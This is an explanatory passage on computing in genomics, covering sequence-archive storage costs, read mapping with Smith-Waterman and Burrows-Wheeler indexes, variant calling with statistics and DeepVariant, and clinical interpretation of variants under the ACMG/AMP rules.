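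A program that analyses reads may take up a few megabytes and the reads themselves petabytes, so it is quicker to send the program to the data. This is the main technical argument for cloud computing in genomics. NCBI copied the SRA's standard files to Google's and Amazon's cloud services in 2019, and its *NIH's Public Sequence Read Archive is now open access on the cloud* (2021) announced free access to the archive's public data.

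The cloud companies sell two kinds of storage. Data in "hot" storage is available immediately. "Cold" storage costs less, but users may wait up to 48 hours for the data and the company charges for retrieving it. The average costs that NIH's working group reported in 2020 give the following for a 300-gigabyte genome:

| Operation | Average cost | One genome | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing | $15 per terabyte per month | $4.50 a month | NIH |
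| Retrieving from cold storage | $27 per terabyte | $8 | NIH |
| Downloading from the cloud | $100 per terabyte | $30 | User's institution |

Downloading the 13.4 petabytes that the SRA then held in its standard format would have cost about $1.3 million and taken 42 years at 10 megabytes a second. Analysing the data in the cloud avoids the download, but users then pay for computing time by the hour. The working group worried that researchers at poorer institutions may have neither the money nor the experience to work this way.

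### The exabyte forecast

The best-known warning about storage is from Stephens, Lee and colleagues (2015), who predicted in *Big Data* that human genomes would need 2 to 40 exabytes of storage by 2025 (an exabyte is 1,000 petabytes). They describe this in the text as the capacity needed by 2025, but in their table heading as a yearly need.

"Big Data: Astronomical or Genomical?" (2015) estimated that 100 million to 2 billion human genomes might be sequenced by 2025, supposing that as many as a quarter of people in developed countries, and half that proportion elsewhere, would have theirs done. Sequencing a genome at 30x coverage produces about 100 billion letters, and a byte holds four letters if the file leaves out quality scores. The total would therefore be 2.5 to 50 exabytes, close to the paper's range of 2 to 40.

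The archives hold far less than the forecast. The SRA has 30 petabytes. China's Genome Sequence Archive had 83 petabytes in August 2025, according to *Database resources of the National Genomics Data Center*, and a second Chinese archive has 16 petabytes, according to AZoLifeSciences' *CNSA Advances Open Biological Data Infrastructure at Petabyte Scale* (2025). Together they hold about 0.13 exabytes, a fifteenth of the low end of the forecast. The gap is wider if the forecast is read as a yearly figure. China's Genome Sequence Archive held about 60 petabytes in December 2024, according to *The GSA Family in 2025*, so it was growing by roughly 35 petabytes a year, less than a fiftieth of 2 exabytes.

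But public archives held perhaps a tenth of the world's reads in 2015, when Stephens and colleagues found that 20 large institutions were using more than 100 petabytes. Nobody publishes a total for hospitals and companies, so comparing bytes can't rule out the low end of the forecasts. Counting letters is a better test. The 108 petabases in the European archive would make about 1.1 million human genomes at 30x if every letter were human, and far from all of them are. Even if the world has ten times as many letters, the total would be 11 million genomes, about a ninth of the lowest forecast.

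The forecast was too high because it extended a period of exceptional growth. Stephens and colleagues noted that sequence production had doubled about every seven months over the previous decade, which included the years when costs collapsed. At that rate, production would grow 145,000-fold in ten more years, compared with about sixfold if it doubled every 45 months. They also plotted slower curves, with doubling every 12 or 18 months, and warned that the later years were hard to predict. Shorter-term forecasts were also too high. *The international nucleotide sequence database collaboration* reported that the partner archives' data had grown tenfold in the four years to 2020 and forecast another tenfold increase in the next four, but at the 2025 rate the data would only double in four years.

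### Searching the whole archive

For most of the SRA's history, researchers could not search all its reads for a particular gene or virus because there was too much data to download and compare. Instead, they searched depositors' descriptions and downloaded the datasets that looked relevant. Those descriptions would not mention a virus that nobody knew was in the sample.

MetaGraph, the system described in *Efficient and accurate search in petabase-scale sequence repositories*, makes the sequences themselves searchable. Indexes of this type cut reads into short overlapping "words" of a fixed length, such as 31 letters, store each different word once, and record which datasets contain it. To search for a gene, the software cuts it into words in the same way and looks for datasets that contain most of them. The index is much smaller than the reads because it drops quality scores and repetition,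 so at 30x coverage, thirty copies of the same stretch of DNA become one entry. Sequencing errors enlarge the index, since a single wrong letter can create up to 31 words that exist nowhere in the genome, but most of these appear only once or twice and the software can remove them.

An index shows that a dataset contains a sequence, but a researcher who wants to check a variant still needs the original reads and their quality scores. The European archive now has more than 37 million sets of raw reads, according to *The European Nucleotide Archive in 2025*, and a match in one of them also means little if the depositor didn't record which tissue, patient or place the sample came from. In June 2026 NCBI announced new standards for SRA submissions to keep the growing data findable and trustworthy, fifteen years after users had complained about the same problem.

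## Read mapping and variant calling: the analysis that was automated

Geneticists also expected to run short of computing time, because software has to map reads and call variants for every genome. Langmead, Trapnell and colleagues (2009) estimated in *Ultrafast and memory-efficient alignment of short DNA sequences to the human genome* that mapping the 140 billion letters from a single sequencing study on one processor would take more than five months with Maq, a popular program, and more than three years with another program, SOAP. Mapping a genome now takes a few hours.

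### Why exact comparison is too slow

The exact way to place a read is the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which Temple Smith and Michael Waterman published in 1981. Picture a table with the read's letters down the side and the reference genome's letters along the top. Each cell holds the best score of any match that ends at that pair of letters, and the software works it out from three neighbouring cells:

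H(i, j) = max{0, H(i−1, j−1) + s, H(i−1, j) − g, H(i, j−1) − g}

Here i is the position in the read and j is the position in the reference, s is a reward if the two letters agree and a penalty if they differ, and g is the penalty for skipping a letter in either sequence. The highest score in the table marks the end of the best match. Building up a large answer from a table of smaller ones is called dynamic programming.

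The method tolerates differences, which is essential, since a read differs from the reference wherever the machine made an error or the person carries a variant. It also always finds the best-scoring place. But it has to fill one cell for every pair of letters:

cells = 10⁹ reads × 150 letters × (3 × 10⁹) letters = 4.5 × 10²⁰

A processor that fills a billion cells a second would need about 14,000 years for this one genome, and a thousand processors would need 14 years. *Lecture 14*, part of a university course on sequence analysis, does the same calculation for a full run of a large sequencing machine, which can produce 20 billion reads, and gets 285,000 processor-years.

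### Seeds and indexes

Almost all of that work is wasted, because a read belongs in one place but the algorithm compares it with the whole genome. Mapping programs instead look up where a short piece of the read, called the seed, occurs exactly in the reference, and run Smith-Waterman only around those places. If each read had one candidate place and the program checked 200 letters there, the billion reads would take about eight hours on one processor instead of 14,000 years.

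This "seed-and-extend" strategy works because most reads closely match the reference. *Technology dictates algorithms* (Alser, Rotman and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 107 mapping programs, puts the error rate of short reads at about one letter in a thousand. A person also differs from the reference at roughly one position in a thousand, so a 150-letter read has about a 74% chance (0.998¹⁵⁰) of matching exactly. Even a read with four differences must contain at least 30 matching letters in a row, because four differences split the other 146 letters into at most five pieces.

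Short seeds match too many wrong places, and long ones are more likely to contain a difference from the reference and match nowhere. *Lecture 14* reports that a 10-letter sequence occurs about 238 times on average in chromosome 1, while a 16-letter sequence that occurs there at all usually occurs once. The widely used program Bowtie 2 takes 22-letter seeds by default. BWA-MEM, also widely used, looks for the longest exact matches it can find, with a minimum of 19 letters, and checks that they appear in the same order and at similar distances in the read and the reference.

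Looking up a seed quickly requires an index, like the one at the back of a book. The simplest kind lists every short sequence in the genome with its positions. Some early programs indexed the reads and then scanned the genome, so they needed a new index for every sample. Later ones index the reference, and a laboratory can reuse that index for every person it sequences. A plain list takes a lot of memory, however. SOAP used 13.6 gigabytes, more than an ordinary desktop computer had in 2009.

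### The Burrows-Wheeler index on a six-letter genome

Bowtie, a program that Langmead and colleagues introduced in 2009, fits its index of the human genome into about 1.3 gigabytes. It uses a rearrangement of text that Michael Burrows and David Wheeler devised in 1994 for compressing files. BWA, which also appeared in 2009, uses the same idea.

Their example is a genome that reads ACAACG. Add a marker, $, which comes before A in the alphabet, to show where the genome ends. Then write out every rotation of the text, moving letters from the front to the back, and sort the rotations alphabetically:

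| Row | Sorted rotation | Last letter | Position of first letter in the genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $ACAACG | G | (end) |
| 2 | AACG$AC | C | 3 |
| 3 | ACAACG$ | $ | 1 |
| 4 | ACG$ACA | A | 4 |
| 5 | CAACG$A | A | 2 |
| 6 | CG$ACAA | A | 5 |
| 7 | G$ACAAC | C | 6 |

The program stores only the column of last letters, GC$AAAC. It doesn't need to store the first letters because they are the same letters in alphabetical order. Each row wraps around, so its last letter comes just before its first letter in the genome.

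The search depends on each letter's occurrences coming in the same order in the first and last columns of this table. The first A in the last column is the same A in the genome as the first A in the first column. The second As match too, as do the third. The order is the same because rows that begin with A are sorted by what follows that A, and rows that end in A are sorted by how they begin, which is also what follows that A.

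To find the read AAC, the program works backwards from its last letter:

1. Rows 5 and 6 begin with C.
2. Both rows end in A, so an A precedes each C. They are the second and third As in the last column, which correspond to the second and third As in the first column, in rows 3 and 4. Those rows begin with AC.
3. Of rows 3 and 4, only row 4 ends in A. It is the first A in the last column, so it corresponds to the first A in the first column, in row 2. That row begins with AAC, and its position is 3.

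The read belongs at the third letter of the genome. The search took one step per letter, and a 100-letter search takes 100 steps however long the genome is. For a human genome, the column is three billion letters long and takes up 750 megabytes at two bits per letter. The program also stores the positions of a sample of rows, and running counts of each letter so that it doesn't have to count from the top of the column.

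Exact search fails when a read contains an error or a variant. Bowtie then goes back, replaces a letter (preferably one with a low quality score), and continues. By default it stops after 125 attempts, so it can miss matches that a slower program would find. In a test on 8.8 million reads, Bowtie mapped 71.9% and Maq 74.7%. But Bowtie mapped more than 25 million 35-letter reads per processor-hour, over 35 times as many as Maq and 300 times as many as SOAP. A single desktop computer with four processor cores mapped a human genome at 14x coverage in about 14 hours.

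The Burrows-Wheeler index probably contributes less to the speed of modern mapping programs than people usually think. Alser and colleagues timed eleven programs on ten human genomes and found no significant difference in speed between those that use this kind of index and those that use plain lists, after allowing for publication year and a few design features. The index's clearer advantage is that it uses less memory.

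A comparison published in 2016 timed mapping programs from four decades on the same simulated reads, a million each for human and yeast. It did not account for differences in accuracy. Running times had fallen roughly in line with Moore's law. New algorithms produced this fall, so faster processors would have added to it. Even so, mapping programs fell far behind sequencing in the years when its cost collapsed. Laboratories coped because mapping had been cheap relative to sequencing at the start and because the work is easy to divide. Software can map each read independently, so a laboratory can spread the reads over as many processors as it can afford.

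### Variant calling as a judgement of probability

When the reference has an A at a position covered by thirty reads, fifteen Gs clearly indicate a variant and a single G a machine error, but counts in between need a calculation.

Assume the machine misreads an A as a G one time in a hundred, and that one position in a thousand carries a variant of this kind. If the G is real, each read has an even chance of coming from either copy of the chromosome. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the G is real:

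odds = (0.001 / 0.999) × 0.5³⁰ / (0.01ᵏ × 0.99³⁰⁻ᵏ)

The first factor is the prior, or how likely a variant was before anyone looked at the reads. The second is how much better a real variant explains the reads than errors do.

| Reads showing G, out of 30 | Probability that the G is real |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 1.2% |
| 6 | 54% |
| 7 | 99.2% |

Two more reads turn a near-certain error into a near-certain variant. A real variant should appear in about fifteen of the thirty reads, so few positions fall in the doubtful range. Positions would often be doubtful at 4x coverage, where two Gs in four reads give only a 39% probability of a variant. This is one reason laboratories pay for 30x.

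The prior also matters. If earlier studies had shown that 30% of people carry one G at this position, five Gs out of thirty would give a probability of 84% instead of 1.2%. *Searching for SNPs with cloud computing* (Langmead, Schatz and colleagues, 2009) tested a caller that adjusts its priors in this way, using simulated reads from chromosome 22 with SNPs (single-letter differences) planted in known places. The caller found 99.8% of the variants already in a public catalogue but 96.3% of the new ones. The lower rate for new variants is a drawback of using priors, because rare variants are often the ones that matter to a patient with an unexplained disorder.

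The calculation multiplies the reads' probabilities together as if their errors were independent, but errors often share a cause. A sequencing machine may repeatedly misread the same difficult sequence, or several reads may come from a similar stretch elsewhere in the genome and all carry the same wrong letter. Seven Gs are much weaker evidence of a variant if one cause could explain them all than if each would need a separate error.

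### Neural networks take over from hand-built statistics

The standard tool of the 2010s, the Genome Analysis Toolkit (GATK), dealt with these problems by combining several statistical models. One estimated the errors in individual letters, another compared reads with possible versions of the sequence, and a third calculated the probability of a variant. A filter then removed calls that resembled known kinds of mistake, using features that experts had chosen by hand. The toolkit worked well on Illumina data, but adapting it to another company's machine meant retuning or extending the models. GATK also assumed that errors were independent, which specialists had long known to be false.

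Poplin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Creating a universal SNP and small indel variant caller* (an indel is a short insertion or deletion), replaced most of this with a single neural network. Their program, DeepVariant, works in three steps:

1. A simple rule marks every position where the reads suggest a possible variant. It is deliberately permissive and produces many false candidates.
2. The software draws the reads around each candidate as a picture, with one row per read and colours for the letters and their quality scores.
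3. A neural network designed for recognising photographs gives the probabilities that the person has no copy of the variant, one copy or two.

Because the network processes all the reads together, it can learn that certain patterns of disagreement usually mean the reads share an error. Poplin and colleagues, at Google and its sister company Verily, gave it no specialised knowledge of genetics and trained it on positions where the correct genotype was already known.

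In its developers' own tests, DeepVariant made 4,652 errors on a sample it had not seen in training, and the next best program they tested made 9,531. They also retrained it on eight datasets from different machines and laboratory methods. On average, 57.6% of the candidates from the permissive rule were real. After the network had judged them, 99.3% were real, but the share of real variants found fell by 2.3%. A network trained on human data did slightly better on mouse DNA than one trained on mouse data, probably because the human truth sets were larger and better.

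### Computing time and cost per genome

Langmead and colleagues also published one of the first careful accounts of what these two steps cost. Their software, Crossbow, ran Bowtie and a variant caller on computers rented from Amazon. For a man's genome at 38x coverage, with 2.7 billion reads, the analysis took just over two and a half hours on 320 processor cores, or nearly three including the time to set up the machines. Rental cost about $85. Copying the reads from Britain to America cost another $28, bringing the total to about $113 and the whole job to 4.5 hours.

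They repeated the job on smaller clusters. With 80 cores it took 6.5 hours and cost $52, so using four times as many cores made the job only 2.3 times faster and 60% more expensive. This was mainly because a few slow tasks kept the other cores waiting, a mild case of the limit described by Amdahl's law.

Five years later, the price had barely changed. In Lockwood's 438-genome project, mapping took an average of 518 core-hours per genome and variant calling about 200, at a cost he put at $35 to $80. Processor time was also similar to Crossbow's, which was about 810 core-hours. Laboratories probably used the gains from better algorithms to do more thorough analysis. Crossbow, for example, detected only single-letter differences, and the first version of Bowtie could not map a read across an insertion or deletion.

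Lockwood feared that computing capacity would soon limit the rate of discovery. He calculated that a laboratory would need 1,450 cores running day and night to keep up with a HiSeq X Ten. These would cost about $450,000, or 4.5% of the $10 million price of the sequencing machines. His estimate assumed that nothing broke down and that work arrived evenly, whereas his own project had needed over 5,000 cores at its peak. But the few centres that could buy the machines could have afforded several times that amount, and others could rent processors by the hour, so computing was a bottleneck only for laboratories that had not budgeted for it.

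Manufacturers have since moved much of the work onto specialised hardware. Graphics chips do thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits the table-filling in Smith-Waterman. In *How AI Is Transforming Genomics*, an article from the chip maker NVIDIA, Vacek claims that the company's software cuts one GATK variant-calling step from 16 hours on ordinary processors to under five minutes. That is at least a 190-fold gain, yet the same article gives the speed-up for the company's variant callers as "up to 80x". These figures also don't measure cost, and graphics chips are expensive to rent.

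Buyers increasingly pay for analysis as part of another bill, as with Illumina's TruPath genome, but its cost still matters to laboratories that do the work themselves. At the lowest rate in Lockwood's estimate, five cents per core-hour, a 2014-style analysis costs $36. That would be more than a third of the combined cost if the chemicals for a genome cost $60, as Ultima claims. *Going From Molecules to Genomic Variations to Scientific Discovery* (2022) still described mapping billions of reads as computationally demanding. Laboratories could save money on analysis, but they can analyse more genomes simply by renting more processors.

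### Why software could take over this step

Mapping finds where each read belongs in the reference genome, and variant calling finds where the person differs from the reference. These tasks are the same for every genome, whatever the patient's symptoms or the reason for the test, so improving the method for one genome improves it for all of them. But judging whether a variant explains a disease has to be done again for each family.

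The question also has an answer that researchers can establish in advance. Genome in a Bottle, a project led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, publishes truth sets for a small number of people whose DNA many laboratories have sequenced with different machines. Each truth set lists the person's variants and marks the regions of the genome where the list is reliable. A developer can sequence the same DNA, run a new program and count its mistakes inside those regions. Two measures matter most:

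recall = real variants found / all real variants

precision = real variants found / all variants reported

Developers often combine them in a single score, F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Scores like these make open contests possible. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sponsored one in which entrants submitted calls for a man's genome without access to the correct answers, and an independent team marked them. DeepVariant, whose developers had trained it on one woman's genome, won the award for single-letter differences with an F1 of 99.95%. It scored 98.98% on short insertions and deletions. The team could judge DeepVariant on its accuracy alone, even though its developers couldn't fully explain which patterns its neural network had learned.

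Developers can use a truth set to train a program as well as to test it. When a company brings out a new sequencing machine, its engineers can sequence a person from the truth set and retrain the program on the data, instead of having experts work out the machine's errors and write new statistical models. Producing a truth set takes a great deal of skilled work, but the amount of work doesn't grow with the number of genomes people analyse afterwards.

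A program may do well on the few people in a truth set and badly on others, so developers usually keep some chromosomes or samples out of training and test on those. A truth set can also reproduce the errors of the sequencing machines used to build it. Asri, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Pangenome-aware DeepVariant*, found that Element Biosciences reads gave more accurate calls than Illumina reads when scored against one truth set but not against another. They suspect this is because the second relied heavily on Illumina data.

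### Accuracy now

Asri and colleagues tested a recent version of DeepVariant on the genome of the man from the FDA contest, using Illumina reads at 35x coverage. It made 125,309 errors, with 99.32% precision and 97.91% recall. Those rates imply that it missed about 95,000 of some 4.5 million real variants and reported about 30,000 false ones.

The result was 27 times worse than in 2018 because the new truth set includes difficult regions that the earlier one left out, some of which short reads can't reach at all. The new set comes from a nearly complete reconstruction of both copies of the man's genome. The earlier score of 99.95% applied only to the easier parts of the genome, so readers who took it as the accuracy for a whole genome were misled. The best combination that Asri and colleagues tried, Element reads with a newer mapping program, made 56,347 errors, while DRAGEN, Illumina's commercial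 software, made 73,745 on Illumina reads.

*Rethinking DeepVariant* notes that clinical guidelines still describe accurate variant calling as a critical bottleneck. "Bottleneck" here refers to the quality of the calls, since hospitals can call variants in as many genomes as they like. If the program misses the variant responsible for a child's disorder, no specialist will see it. These misses are concentrated in a few kinds of sequence.

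**Repetitive regions.** When a read fits several places equally well, most mapping programs pick one at random, according to Alser and colleagues, which greatly reduces the number of variants that can be found. The programs also mark such reads as unreliable, and variant callers may ignore them. In long duplicated segments, Asri and colleagues' best Illumina pipeline had a recall of 93.76%, missing about one variant in sixteen. True recall in these regions is probably lower, because the new truth set leaves out about 80% of the sequence in duplicated segments whose copies are more than 99% identical, so nobody can score programs there or train them on correct answers.

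Misplaced reads can produce false discoveries too. Some studies look for variants that change the activity of a gene far away in the genome. Alser and colleagues cite work showing that mapping errors alone had caused most signals of this kind.

DeepVariant and similar programs handle changes of fewer than 50 letters. If a person lacks a stretch of 10,000 letters, software has to infer the loss from indirect signs in short reads. Fewer reads than usual cover the region, or the two halves of one read map to places 10,000 letters apart. BWA-MEM can report such split reads, and other programs look for clusters of them. Longer reads can span many rearrangements, but early long reads had error rates of about 15%. One technique greatly reduces errors by reading the same molecule thirty times or more, which uses up much of the machine's output.

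**Gaps and bias in the reference genome.** The reference genome that most laboratories use has gaps. Reads from a missing stretch either match nowhere or map to a similar sequence elsewhere, where they can look like variants. Similar problems arise where a person's DNA differs greatly from the reference, even if the reference is complete. One remedy is a pangenome, a reference that combines the genomes of many people. The first human pangenome contains 88 copies of the genome, from 44 people.

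A pangenome will not contain every variant. *Accurate short-read alignment through r-index-based pangenome indexing* compared a pangenome with the truth set for one man in the MHC, a region of immune genes that varies greatly between people. The pangenome included 81% of his single-letter differences and 63% of his short insertions and deletions. Mapping his reads to it still helped DeepVariant find some of the variants missing from the pangenome.

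A pangenome can also cause calling errors, as a strong prior can. When Asri and colleagues gave DeepVariant the pangenome alongside the reads, it corrected 9,272 errors in single-letter calls and introduced 5,497 new ones. Some of the new errors were false variants that the program called because they were common in the 88 genomes. The team expects this problem to affect people of African ancestry more, because African populations have kept more genetic diversity. They suggest matching each patient with the most similar genomes from a larger collection.

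## Deciding which variant explains a patient's disease

Of the four or five million variants on the child's list, probably only one or two cause the disorder. Software can cut the list to a handful using information already in databases. People then judge the remaining variants one at a time, and this step has stayed slow.

### From millions of variants to a handful

Suppose the child's parents are healthy and the laboratory has sequenced them too. Wright, Beaumont and colleagues (2026), in *The average individual genome*, counted the variants in more than 900,000 adults from two research collections, UK Biobank and the American programme All of Us. Going by their counts, the filters would work roughly like this:

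| Filter | Variants left |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3 to 5.3 million |
| Rare (an allele frequency below 1%, so fewer than one chromosome copy in a hundred carries it) | About 70,000 |
| Likely to change a protein | A few hundred |
| Present in the child but in neither parent | About 1 (0 to 6) |
| In a gene that fits the symptoms | 0 or 1 |

The third figure is an estimate, scaled up from the counts for known disease genes.

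The frequency filter removes most of the variants, because a variant that many healthy people carry can't cause a rare and severe disorder. The protein filter keeps missense variants, which swap one of a protein's building blocks (amino acids) for another, and variants that cut the protein short or destroy it. An average person has about 9,600 missense variants and 229 that probably disable a gene, and most of these are common and harmless.

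The parents' genomes help most when one damaged copy of a gene is enough to cause the disorder. Since both parents are healthy, the variant probably arose in the egg or sperm. Everyone has about 60 such new variants, but only about one falls in the protein-coding part of a gene. If the disorder occurs only when both copies are damaged, the software looks for a gene in which the child inherited a rare variant from each parent.

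The match to symptoms is the hardest filter to define. Wright and colleagues used a list of 4,262 genes with reasonable evidence linking them to a single-gene disorder, out of nearly 20,000 that code for proteins. If the child's symptoms are distinctive and fit only 100 genes, a new variant has about a 0.5% chance of landing in one of them by accident, so a match is strong evidence. For general developmental delay, which might fit 1,000 genes, the chance is 5%.

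Without the parents' genomes, the list is longer. On average, a person carries about 50 rare variants of uncertain significance in known disease genes. If these were spread evenly, about one would fall among the 100 genes and about twelve among the 1,000. A vague description of the symptoms therefore adds hours to the specialists' work.

A strict protein filter also drops the roughly 11,000 variants in an average person that change a gene's letters but not its protein. But software predicts that about 23 of them disturb splicing, the process by which the cell cuts and joins a gene's message before making the protein.

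The method works well when the disorder is severe and the gene is known. Davies (2013), in *The $1,000 Genome… the $1 Million Interpretation?*, describes Nicholas Volker, a boy born in 2004 who had undergone more than 100 operations for inflamed intestines. His exome, which cost about $75,000 to sequence, contained 16,000 variants. Researchers traced his illness to one of them, a missense variant in the gene XIAP. The finding pointed to an immune disorder, and doctors treated him with a bone marrow transplant.

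### Combining the evidence on one variant

For the variants that survive the filters, most laboratories follow rules that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) issued in 2015 together with a second professional body, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP). *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* (Richards, Aziz et al., 2015) lists 28 types of evidence, each with a code and a strength. Sixteen count towards harm and twelve against it. The combination of evidence found for a variant puts it in one of five classes: pathogenic (harmful), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign (harmless) or benign.

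"Likely" means more than 90% certain, a threshold the working group called arbitrary. Variants with a 10% to 90% chance of causing disease are classed as uncertain, so that class includes both variants that specialists strongly suspect and variants they nearly dismiss.

Most of the specialists the group consulted wanted a points system, but the group refused because points would imply a precision that the evidence did not have. A points version came into use later. Supporting evidence is worth 1 point, moderate 2, strong 4 and very strong 8, with negative points for evidence of harmlessness. A total of 0 to 5 classes a variant as uncertain, 6 to 9 as likely pathogenic, and 10 or more as pathogenic (Tejura, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance*).

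Here is an invented example. The child has a missense variant in a gene that is known to cause a disorder like hers, and the laboratory gathers the evidence in this order:

| Evidence | Code | Strength | Total points | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the population databases has the variant | PM2 | Moderate | 2 | Uncertain |
| Several programs predict damage to the protein | PP3 | Supporting | 3 | Uncertain |
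| Neither parent's sample contains it | PM6 | Moderate | 5 | Uncertain |
| An identity test confirms that both are her biological parents | PS2, replacing PM6 | Strong | 7 | Likely pathogenic |
| A well-established laboratory test shows that the protein fails | PS3 | Strong | 11 | Pathogenic |

The original combining rules give the same class in every row. The variant moved out of the uncertain class because of a test of the parents' identity, which does not measure any effect on the protein. Without that test, a sample mix-up or an egg donation could explain why the variant seemed new.

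The University of Maryland School of Medicine's *Genetic Variant Interpretation Tool*, a web page with a checkbox for each code, combines the codes automatically. Deciding which boxes to tick is harder, because the specialist has to know how each gene causes disease. Even a variant that cuts a protein short, seemingly the easiest case, can earn the one "very strong" code only in genes where losing the protein causes disease. CFTR, the cystic fibrosis gene, is one of these. In MYH7, where altered proteins cause a thickened heart muscle, losing one copy is not known to cause disease, and Richards and colleagues warn against calling such a variant harmful on that evidence alone.

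Evidence from relatives also takes time to collect, because the family must have enough affected members and they must agree to give blood. An affected parent who carries an irrelevant variant has a one in two chance of passing it to each affected child. Three affected children would all inherit it by chance one time in eight, and six would all inherit it one time in 64.

### What population databases ruled out

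Cheap sequencing made one kind of evidence far better. To see why, consider a disorder that affects one person in 50,000, develops in everyone who carries the variant, and needs only one damaged copy. The carriers of any single variant that causes it can't outnumber the patients. Each carrier has the variant on one of two chromosome copies, so

highest possible allele frequency = 1 / (2 × 50,000) = 1 in 100,000

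If the disorder requires two damaged copies of a gene and affects one person in 10,000, a variant that causes it can have a population frequency of at most 1 in 100, the square root of 1 in 10,000. A more common variant can't be the cause, however convincing the original report was.

This test requires a database of many people. The Exome Aggregation Consortium (ExAC) pooled exomes from separate studies, and its successor, the Genome Aggregation Database (gnomAD), covers hundreds of thousands of people. If a variant is missing from n chromosome copies, its frequency is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

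| Collection | People | If the variant is absent, its frequency is probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 Genomes Project, early release | 1,092 | 1 in 730 |
| ExAC in 2015 | 61,486 | 1 in 41,000 |
| UK Biobank and All of Us | 905,371 | 1 in 600,000 |

A variant with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 is a hundred times too common to cause the disorder in the example. It would appear about twice on average in the 1000 Genomes data, with an 11% chance of not appearing at all, and about 123 times in ExAC.

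Many entries in the older catalogues of disease variants were downgraded or dropped on review. Dewey, Grove and colleagues (2014), in *Clinical Interpretation and Implications of Whole-Genome Sequencing*, reviewed the variants of twelve adults without inherited disease and downgraded 69% of those that databases listed as disease-causing. *Identification of Medically Actionable Secondary Findings in the 1000 Genomes* (2015) started from 237 listed disease variants and kept 15 after reading the literature. Frequency was only part of the reason, as some listings were based on weak published evidence. Richards and colleagues note that many databases never checked the evidence themselves.

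The frequency test has exceptions. Richards and colleagues treat a frequency above 5% as enough to call a variant benign without other evidence. In UK Biobank participants of African ancestry, the sickle-cell variant has a frequency of 8%. It causes disease in people with two copies and persists because one copy protects against malaria. Anyone who applied the 5% rule to that group without knowing this would wrongly classify a well-understood disease variant as benign.

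The databases are also less useful for patients from poorly sampled populations. A variant that is common in such a population looks rare, so the laboratory can't dismiss it. Wright and colleagues found that people of European ancestry had more variants that ClinVar lists as harmful, while people of other ancestries had more uncertain ones. Sequencing more people from the poorly sampled populations would directly reduce the specialists' work on these patients' cases.

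### Hours per variant, and how often reviewers agree

Dewey and colleagues timed this work at Stanford, where software picked 90 to 127 rare variants per participant for review. A team of three genetic counsellors, three doctors with computing expertise and a molecular pathologist searched the literature on each variant and classified it, and at least two people checked every decision. Each variant took a median of 54 minutes, with a range of 5 minutes to nearly four hours. Their estimate of the labour implies about 96 hours per participant, more than two working weeks.

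To measure agreement, six of the professionals independently classified 18 randomly chosen variants. The result was a kappa of 0.52. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means reviewers agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 means they always agree, so 0.52 is about halfway. The team used nine categories, and some of the disagreements would have been between neighbouring ones. On the more practical question of whether to report a variant, kappa was 0.83. The test was small, with eighteen variants and six people from one hospital, but it helps explain why Austin-Tse and colleagues recommend that two trained people agree on every variant the laboratory keeps or discards, even though this adds time and cost.

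Later measurements vary widely, mostly because they measure different things:

| Source | What the reviewers did | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Dewey and colleagues, 2014 | Literature search, classification and second review | 54 minutes per variant |
| *Identification of Medically Actionable Secondary Findings in the 1000 Genomes*, 2015 | Literature screening only | About 1.5 hours per variant |
| *ClinLabGeneticist*, 2015 | Review with the evidence on one screen | 1 to 2 minutes for most variants, up to about 15 |
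| *GeneTerpret*, 2022 | Shortlisting and classifying for a child and both parents | 3 to 10 hours by hand, 15 to 20 minutes with the software |

In the study of the 1000 Genomes data, reading about the 237 variants took roughly 355 hours. Specialists then spent about 30 hours on the 15 that remained. So more than 90% of the time went into reading, and the team rejected nearly all of the variants it read about.

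The two fast results come from the developers of the software, who had an interest in a large improvement. They are plausible, since much of a reviewer's time goes on finding papers and copying facts between databases, and a program can do that. But the variants that took one or two minutes with *ClinLabGeneticist* lacked clear evidence of harm, and a reviewer with nothing to read finishes quickly and leaves the variant uncertain. *GeneTerpret*'s developers tested it with four scientists at their own centre, each of whom had at least 20 families.

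*Prevalence of pathogenic/likely pathogenic variants in the 24 cancer genes* (2018) reports that reviewers took significantly longer on the first variant in a gene than on later ones, because they had to learn about the gene first. Part of the work therefore resembles the fixed part of the running time in Gustafson's programs. A laboratory spends less time on each variant if it sees many patients with variants in the same gene, or if it can use another group's work on that gene.

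The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a programme funded by the US National Institutes of Health, tries to share that work. Its expert panels write and publish versions of the 2015 rules for particular genes, and settle cases on which laboratories disagree. According to Riggs (2026), 40 panels had full approval in April 2026 and 76 existed at some stage of development. A panel may cover several genes, but more than 4,000 genes have a known link to disease.

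Shared rules didn't remove disagreement between laboratories. *Performance of ACMG/AMP variant interpretation guidelines among nine laboratories* (Amendola, 2016) tested the 2015 rules on 99 variants, and the laboratories agreed on 70 after emails and conference calls. Disagreement seems less common in routine work. *Assessment of Interlaboratory Variation in the Interpretation of Genomic Test Results* (2020) found clinically important conflicts over 201 of 22,676 variants in epilepsy genes, fewer than 1%. But 72% of the 22,676 had come from a single laboratory, so no conflict was possible. Among the rest, the rate was about 3%.

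### Two million uncertain variants

Better software and clearer rules help when the evidence exists somewhere, but for most variants in ClinVar it doesn't. The archive held 2.8 million variants in March 2024, according to the tracking site ClinVar Miner (2024), and about 4 million by December 2025, according to Wright and colleagues. Of these, about 2 million were of uncertain significance and about 300,000 were pathogenic or likely pathogenic. The uncertain share is higher for missense variants, at above 90% according to Tejura and colleagues.

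More data has not reduced the share of uncertain variants, at least in the genes that laboratories test most. *ClinVar Database Evolution and Impact on Potential Pathogenic Germline Variant Reporting* followed 24 cancer genes from March 2022 to March 2024. The number of variants grew by 52%, but the uncertain share only fell from 77.4% to 77.1%. Laboratories resolved some old variants, but new uncertain ones kept the share almost unchanged.

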